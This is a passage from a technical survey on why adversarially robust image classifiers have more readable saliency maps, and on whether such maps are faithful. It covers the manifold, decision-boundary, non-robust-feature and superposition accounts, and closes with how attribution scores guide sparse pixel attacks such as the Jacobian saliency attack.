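*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares the gradient with the data as a whole instead of with one image. Most grids of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers usually assume that photographs lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than that space, called the data manifold. A small on-manifold change moves an image along the surface towards a similar photograph, while an off-manifold change moves it perpendicular to the surface and makes it less like a photograph.

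A model has relative off-manifold robustness if noise perpendicular to the surface causes only a small part of its total response to noise. For Gaussian noise $u$ with perpendicular part $u_{\text{off}}$, the definition requires

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \leq \rho_1$$

for some small $\rho_1$. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For very small noise, the change in output is the inner product of the gradient and the noise. Its average square is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient, and for perpendicular noise only the perpendicular part of the gradient counts.

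For example, suppose $x_2$ is zero in all the data, so the manifold is the $x_1$ axis. With weights $(1, 3)$, the perpendicular part accounts for $9/10$ of the gradient's squared length, and off-manifold noise causes 90% of the response. With weights $(1, 0)$, off-manifold noise causes none of the response. The theorem shows that off-manifold robustness and gradients along the manifold are the same property, but not that training produces either one.

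A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal (the pixels that carry information about the label) and a distractor (the pixels independent of the label). If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. Its gradient is

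$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

The distractor contributes the same amount to $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ for every class $j$. The class probabilities sum to one, so these contributions cancel and only the signal remains. The proof assumes that the gradients of the class densities lie along the data manifold. The data distribution must also be blurred with noise, because the Bayes-optimal classifier is otherwise undefined off the manifold.

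To get from this ideal classifier to real networks and human observers, the account needs two hypotheses:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For vanishing noise, off-manifold robustness and gradients along the manifold are equivalent | Theorem |
| The gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie along the signal manifold | Theorem, under the assumptions above |
| Gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie along the signal manifold | Hypothesis |
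| Robust networks are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold | Hypothesis |

The last hypothesis is surprising because robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally. The argument for it is that a penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. A classifier needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so reducing it raises the training loss. Training should therefore reduce off-manifold sensitivity first, since doing so does not raise the loss on the data. A penalty on squared weights is known to keep a linear model's weights within the span of the training data, but for deep networks the evidence is empirical.

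### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, including randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the data manifold. To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient with the score of a diffusion model, which is the direction in which a small change most increases the image's probability. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which matches human judgements well.

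The results fell into three regimes. Weakly robust networks were accurate, but off-manifold noise changed their output more than on-manifold noise did, and their gradients were not perceptually aligned. As training put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. In this middle, "Bayes-aligned" regime, the networks were still accurate and their gradients most resembled the diffusion model's score. Excessively robust networks also lost on-manifold sensitivity, their accuracy fell steeply, and their gradients became less aligned. The same decline occurred on a smaller version of ImageNet.

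More robustness does not always improve the maps, because if a network barely responds to changes between one plausible image and another, its gradient cannot show the differences between classes.

These measurements test the hypotheses only indirectly. The autoencoder estimates the data manifold, whereas the hypotheses concern the signal manifold. The diffusion score covers the whole image, so a gradient could match it partly by resembling the background. A separate experiment addressed this by adding the letter "A" as a distractor above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. That fits the hypothesis, although a fixed letter on a blank background is an easy distractor.

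The account also predicts that in some cases no amount of robustness will make the gradient map clearer. If backgrounds help predict the label, as they may when the classes are many and varied, the whole image is signal, and even a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient would highlight all of it.

### A theorem about sparse maps

Srinivas and colleagues do not prove why robust training should produce the gradients they describe. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about a narrower property, the tendency of these gradient maps to concentrate on a few pixels. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with two classes.

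They rewrite adversarial training as ordinary training with two added penalties. One is the usual penalty on large weights. The other measures how far the output can move in the wrong direction within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this penalty approaches the average size of the input gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. For $L_\infty$ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute derivatives:

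$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\Big|\Big].$$

In the theorem, the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while both penalties shrink at matched rates. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, this one minimises the sum of the gradient penalty and a measure of complexity. Absolute-value penalties favour exact zeros, as the lasso does for weights, which explains why the maps are sparse.

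The rewritten objective equals adversarial training only for certain losses, such as the absolute error. The theorem also assumes that the data have a positive density throughout the input region, so it does not cover the thin manifold described in the previous account. Sparsity also cannot fully explain why robust maps are readable, because Srinivas and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients after $L_2$ adversarial training. The dual norm for $L_2$ attacks is Euclidean length, which does not favour zeros in the same way.

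### Nearby decision boundaries

Another account is that a map is clear when it describes the nearest decision boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) uses "normal" to mean perpendicular. In a linear model, the gradient is perpendicular to the only boundary. In a ReLU network, the gradient at $x$ depends on the linear region that contains $x$. If the nearest boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular only to the extension of some plane that is not a real boundary there.

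Let $x'$ be the closest boundary point to $x$ and $n$ the normal vector there. Wang and colleagues show that if the saliency map changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, then

$$\|n - \nabla S(x)\|_2 \leq \lambda\, \|x - x'\|_2.$$

This follows almost directly from the definitions if the gradient at $x'$ is the normal vector. With several classes, the normal vector is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so the mismatch term from the alignment bound also appears here. A robust network tends to have a smoother gradient, which lowers $\lambda$ on the right-hand side, but its boundary is farther away, which increases the distance there. The bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls faster than the distance grows. For a one-layer network under randomised smoothing, a second theorem bounds the difference between the two gradients by a quantity proportional to $1/\sigma$.

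In their experiments on ResNet-50, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 59.9 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.23 for a robust one. On ImageNet, $L_2$ adversarial training reduced this distance from 8.48 to 0.41. Some of these distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length one, so the gradients were not scaled to unit length. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training makes gradients smaller, so some of the reduction may reflect shorter gradients rather than better agreement in direction.

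Wang and colleagues also turned the idea into attribution methods that work on any network. The boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at the closest adversarial example instead of at the image. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses that adversarial example as the baseline. They tested both on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by measuring the share of the attribution that fell inside a box drawn around the object:

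| Method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The first two rows count against the simplest version of the explanation. If ordinary maps were unclear because they missed the nearest boundary, taking the gradient at that boundary should have improved them, but it made no difference. The robust network did better with either gradient, which suggests that its boundaries themselves depend more on the object. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that one boundary segment provides too little information, and their integrated version does improve on ordinary Integrated Gradients.

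Boundary-based Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but its scores add up to the margin over the boundary. As with AttEXplore, the adversarial baseline gives higher scores to the features to which the output is most sensitive. In the linear example with weights 4, 1 and 0, $x_1$ scores 1.32 and $x_2$ scores 0.08, the reverse of their ranking from a zero baseline.

### Readable maps and faithful maps

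These accounts all concern what a map looks like or where its scores fall, not whether it faithfully reflects what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A person cannot check this by looking at the map, because a map that resembles the object matches what the person expected to see.

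A network's saliency maps can look clear or noisy regardless of how robust it is. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, and so also the predictions, the loss and the distance to the boundary. But it changes the input gradient of every class score by $\nabla h(x)$. If $h(x) = \tfrac{k}{2}\|x\|_2^2$, the change is $kx$, a scaled copy of the image. With a large enough $k$, even a fragile network has saliency maps that look just like its inputs. Another choice of $h$ would fill a robust network's maps with noise.

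*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The paper adds that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack used in training depends on the gradients. This argument does not apply to the construction above, which leaves the loss unchanged on adversarial examples too. The construction does not affect the gradients of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues plotted, because they depend only on differences between scores. Nothing in ordinary training favours adding such a function, but whether a trained network's maps are faithful has to be tested by experiment.

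In some experiments, the gradients of robust networks identify relevant features more accurately than those of ordinary networks. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from an MNIST digit block and a meaningless pattern block, placed in random order. Only the digit determined the label. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the meaningless block feature leakage, because the gradient marks a place where the digit appears in other images.

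Researchers also tested real photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained a new network on each version. If the gradients rank features well, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. Robust networks passed this test consistently, whereas ordinary ones sometimes failed badly. Because the test trains new networks, it measures how much information the pixels carry about the label. The original network may have used other pixels.

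Attribution maps can also disagree with tests of how a network behaves. For *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) drew masks by hand around the objects in 1,200 photographs. For five of six attribution methods, adversarial training raised the ratio of attribution on the object to attribution on the background. Moayeri and colleagues had reported that adversarially trained networks are relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ones. Santos and colleagues reply that the experimental conditions differed and that the earlier study gave no estimates of uncertainty. If both findings are correct, the maps of robust networks understate how much these networks depend on the background.

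In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the readability and faithfulness of gradient maps from the same networks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. To measure readability, they asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate the maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them. To measure faithfulness, they used ROAD, a deletion test that fills the gaps with plausible values and measures the damage to the prediction, so a higher score is better.

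| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating: trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

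Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point but hardly changed the faithfulness of the same kind of map. On the larger photographs of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ROAD score for plain gradients was 0.13 with and without adversarial training. The students' greater trust in the robust networks is a particular concern because these networks made about twice as many mistakes on clean images.

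Adversarial training helped Integrated Gradients more, raising its ROAD score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, though not on Fashion-MNIST. So robust training can make some maps more faithful, but the gain depends on the attribution method, and people looking at gradient maps are not responding to it.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found a similar separation with a different kind of robustness. It studied networks trained with guidance about which parts of an image to use, on data that contained a misleading shortcut. Networks that relied less on the shortcut did not necessarily have more plausible explanations, or vice versa.

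The sharper of two maps for the same network can be the less faithful one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a variant of Grad-CAM produced maps confined to the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM covered the whole hand. When the researchers kept only the region highlighted by the variant, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because the network also used the rest of the hand. This study did not involve robust training, but the sparse maps of robust networks could mislead readers in the same way.

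Robust networks also do not necessarily classify images as people do, although the original invariance argument might suggest that they would. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. On images designed to divide other pairs of networks, each of the four robust classifiers predicted a participant's answers better than chance, but less accurately than the other participants' majority answer did. The same was true of 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images.

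## Whether a noisy map shows an error or what the model uses

When the gradient map of an ordinary network looks like noise, the attribution method may be failing, or the network may rely on patterns that people cannot see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise encodes learned features or comes from the method's limits.

A saliency map contains no calculation error, because backpropagation gives the exact derivative. It can still mislead if the derivative at one point describes the prediction poorly. Researchers had blamed the noise in these maps on saturation, where the score is flat, and on sudden jumps in the gradient. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) argues that nobody had rigorously verified these explanations. It proposes that irrelevant features produce positive activations, which pass through the ReLUs. Its remedy, RectGrad,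 blocks the gradient at the units with these activations during backpropagation. But a feature that looks irrelevant to a person may still help the network predict the label.

### The argument from non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks do rely on patterns people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

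$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but the attacker can make this average negative.

For example, suppose that $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 and matches the label $y$ 90% of the time, while $x_2$ is always $0.05y$. After scaling, their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 1. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can lower the correlation for $x_1$ to 0.7 and reverse the one for $x_2$ to −1. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is therefore always right on clean data and always wrong under attack, while one that uses only $x_1$ is right 90% of the time in both cases.

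The argument has five steps:

1. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any feature that predicts the label.
2. Standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features.
3. Ordinary networks therefore come to rely on these features, and attacks succeed by reversing them.
4. People do not perceive these features, since they see the same object before and after the attack.
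5. As long as a network relies on them, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

The second and third steps need evidence, and the experiments address them.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one.
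3. Perturb the image, by at most 0.5 in $L_2$ norm, so that the network assigns it the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, every training label looks wrong to a person. For instance, pictures of birds are all labeled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

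| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, because a network that had learned the visible patterns would follow the shifted labels and call a clean picture of a bird a cat. On CIFAR-10, only 16.2% of the new network's answers followed the shifted labels, while 43.7% were correct. The network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also held for unperturbed images. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on those images classified 5.8% of the clean images correctly and followed the shifted labels for 65.5%.

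They also tried removing non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of a robust network. Ordinary training on the changed images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under attacks of size 0.25. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original images gave only 4.5%, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. So the data accounts for part of the vulnerability.

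### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters independently replicated the relabelling experiment. The disagreement was about what the experiment meant.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that an attack towards "cat" adds faint traces of ordinary cat features. To measure this, Goh trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test images, a sizeable part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. (Goh compares it with 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Leakage therefore weakens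 the evidence from the random-target experiment but does not explain the fixed-target result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

so it pushes the target network $f$ towards the wrong class $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$ keep the correct label $y$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples, clean accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

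Nakkiran also described a dataset that should have no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after a ResNet18 had trained on 10,000 of these images until it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs in the models would not remove the ones that do. They added that Nakkiran's result supports a link between transfer and useful features, because networks also failed to learn from the examples that did not transfer. This is a fair reply. They also said that networks trained on the fixed-target images learn the non-robust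 patterns better than the visible ones, but this depends on the attack. It held in their own experiment, whereas in Nakkiran's $L_\infty$ replication with PGD, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels 40.4% of the time and the true labels 23.7%.

In the same discussion, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify clean images by training on another model's errors, so the relabelling result is one case of learning from wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the model that made the errors can pass on useful features in this way only if it has them.

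Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that non-robust features are useful only for one kind of training. They extracted robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from supervised networks, then trained new networks on each version in four ways, three of which use labels only for a final linear classifier. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy from the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. That matters for whether the features reveal anything deep about images, but a supervised classifier that takes a shortcut still relies on it, so a faithful explanation has to include it.

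### What a faithful map should look like

In the earlier example, a faithful map of the classifier that uses $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, even though a person would hardly notice a value of 0.05. A faithful map of an ordinary image network should look strange for the same reason. Ilyas and colleagues warn that some methods, including SmoothGrad, make maps more readable by imposing assumptions about what an explanation should look like, and that this can hide features the network uses. SmoothGrad's maps describe the smoothed classifier, which may respond less to patterns that small changes reverse.

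A strange map is not necessarily faithful. Nakkiran's attack shows that a network can be very sensitive to changes that carry almost no generalisable information about the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the resulting examples "adversarial bugs", to separate them from examples that use non-robust features. A saliency map records both kinds of sensitivity, so it can accurately show how the score would change but show little of what made the prediction correct. The patterns may also be partly visible, since Menn and colleagues found recognisable shapes when they averaged perturbations from many networks.

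### Interference between features in superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, rather than a function that predicts the label. Suppose feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length one and is active with strength $a_i$. The activations are $h = \sum_i a_i w_i$, and the network reads a feature by taking the inner product with its direction:

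$$w_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, all the directions can be perpendicular and the sum is zero. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so features interfere with one another. This arrangement is called superposition, and it works well when few features are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the example of three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. Each pair has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$, so the readout of the first feature is

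$$a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3.$$

If only the first feature is active, with $a_1 = 1$, the three readouts are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. Raising the other two features by $t$ each lowers the first feature's readout by $t$. At $t = 0.3$, the first readout is $0.7$. The other two are $-0.35$, so the ReLU still outputs zero for them and hides the change. At $t = 1$, the three directions cancel, and the network cannot distinguish the input from an all-zero input.

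The gradient of the first readout with respect to the three features is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which has length $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can lower the readout by $1.22\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ if the directions were perpendicular. When $d$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, this factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$, or about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

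The same gradient suggests a different explanation for noisy maps. It correctly marks two unrelated features that are absent from the input, because changing either would change the readout. But gradient times input gives $(1, 0, 0)$, because neither feature contributes to the readout's current value. In an image network, each interfering feature would have its own pattern of pixels, and many faint patterns added together could look like noise. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values would not remove these patterns, because the pixels in an absent feature's pattern need not be zero.

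### The evidence of Gorton and Lewis

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. The theoretical evidence is that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including their noisy appearance and their transfer between models. Under this account, they propose but do not test the idea that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

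Two more lines of evidence come from a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features were active across 30 models, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks derived from the known weights. Gradient attacks showed the same trend, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, so this result alone could be misleading.

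The reverse experiment helps with that problem. Gorton and Lewis trained the toy models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples, which reduced vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one. Some robust models were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

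The fourth line of evidence uses ResNet18 networks that other researchers trained on ImageNet at four levels of robustness. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. At any number of active units, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But activations that vary in simpler ways might also be easier to rebuild, even if the features overlap just as much.

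In the same study, PGD also increased the average number of active autoencoder units in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The PGD result is consistent with an attack that works through many interfering features, though other unusual inputs might also activate more units.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports conflicting evidence from Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over autoencoder units. Adversarial training increased the estimated number on simple tasks with ample capacity and reduced it when the task was complex or capacity was tight. The survey concludes that controlled examples link features sharing directions to vulnerability, but that how much this sharing matters in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

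### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper that first appeared in October 2025, tested more specific predictions. Their synthetic task presents a network with evidence for $k$ classes and asks which class has the most. A linear layer compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, and a second layer scores class $c$ with a direction $w_c$. The best small perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$ is proportional to

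$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

PGD perturbations matched this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which a gradient attack would follow in any linear network, with or without superposition.

The controls are more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they held the layer's size fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. Attacks also transferred more often between separately trained networks that arranged their features similarly. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strongly correlated inputs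 forced the arrangements to be nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, another kind of image network, with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the score changes for all classes except the original and target with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between actual and predicted changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

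According to the survey, the accuracy of these networks under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlap between the class directions were the main cause of vulnerability, widening the layer should have raised it. The interference seems to affect the form of the attack but not whether one exists. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

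### Where the accounts meet and where they conflict

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. Using the same kind of toy model, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of 70 others by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

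The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it likely. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 at the highest sparsity, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Dropping a weak feature adds little to the loss because the loss squares the errors. The task is to reconstruct the input, so no feature predicts a class label, and "non-robust" means weak. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the original definition. The result shows that the chain can occur in a toy model, but not that it occurs in image networks.

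The accounts still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it interferes with them. In the two-number example, a classifier that uses $x_2$ is vulnerable even without superposition, so extra dimensions would not help. In the 120-degree example, one extra dimension would remove the interference without changing the data. Neither account covers Nakkiran's black and white images, where the network became fragile by memorising wrong labels.

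An experiment that reduced interference in a real network without changing its data could help to separate the two explanations. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fine-tuned language models to represent activations as sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular features, and preserved performance on the task. The paper leaves open whether this also makes a model harder to attack.

The two accounts imply different ways to make an attribution readable. If non-robust features cause the noise, attributing the prediction to internal features instead of pixels will not be enough, because some of those features will respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Only a differently trained network will have explanations that are both faithful and readable. If interference causes the noise, a pixel map blends many features that might each be readable, and attributing the prediction to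 internal features could separate them without retraining. The scores would need to measure contribution rather than sensitivity, because the sensitivity scores in the 120-degree example still mark two absent features. They would also depend on finding the right features, and a sparse autoencoder can split one feature across several units or merge different ones.

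## Using attributions to guide attacks

An attacker can exploit a gradient map whether its noise comes from non-robust features, interference or both. Some attacks use attributions to choose which input features to change. This choice matters when the attacker can change only a few of them. Other attacks, mostly transfer attacks, use attributions to choose which of a network's internal features to disrupt. All of these attacks try to change the prediction, not the explanation, and they do not try to keep the attribution map looking normal while the label changes.

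### Choosing which pixels to change

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead changed a few pixels as much as possible. Their attack starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ for every feature $i$ and class $c$. The Jacobian keeps a feature's effect on each class separate, whereas a saliency map shows the derivatives for only one class and the gradient of the loss combines all the classes.

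They illustrated the idea with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs between 0 and 1. Each input stands for its nearest whole number, so $(1, 0.37)$ and $(1, 0.43)$ both stand for $(1, 0)$, and the correct output for both is 0. The network outputs 0.11 at $(1, 0.37)$ but 0.95 at $(1, 0.43)$. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ spikes in this region and is close to zero when either input is near 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivative to see that increasing $x_2$ by 0.06 is enough to make the output wrong at $(1, 0.37)$ but would barely change it at $(1, 0)$.

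With several classes, the attacker picks a target class $t$ and computes two numbers for each feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The adversarial saliency score is $a_i\,|b_i|$ if $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is negative, and zero otherwise. A high score means that raising the feature raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of all the other classes. The search is greedy:

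1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score the features and pick the best.
3. Change that feature by a fixed amount.
4. Repeat until the network assigns the target class or the number of changed features reaches a cap.

On images of digits, very few single pixels met both conditions, so the attack scored pairs of pixels instead. Suppose one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$. Neither meets both conditions alone, but their sums, $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, do, and give the pair a score of about 26.6. The attack turned each chosen pixel fully white and did not change it again.

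Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits, and tried to make it misclassify each digit as each of the nine others. They succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. These figures are now of historical interest because the network was small and undefended. The changes were visible as white dots, but when they affected less than about 14% of the pixels, people still read 90% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 95.3% of the originals.

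The search never undoes a step, so some of the changed pixels may be unnecessary. The average of 32 pixels is therefore an upper bound on the average size of the minimal $L_0$ perturbation.

### How the score differs from an explanation

The adversarial saliency score is computed for a class that the network did not choose, so it cannot explain the original label. It also counts how much a feature lowers the other classes' scores, which the target class's saliency map leaves out. Suppose that raising feature 1 by one unit adds 3 to the target's score and lowers the others' combined score by 0.1, while raising feature 2 by one unit adds 1 and lowers the others by 3. The saliency map ranks feature 1 first, by 3 to 1, but the adversarial score multiplies the two effects and ranks feature 2 first, by 3 to 0.3.

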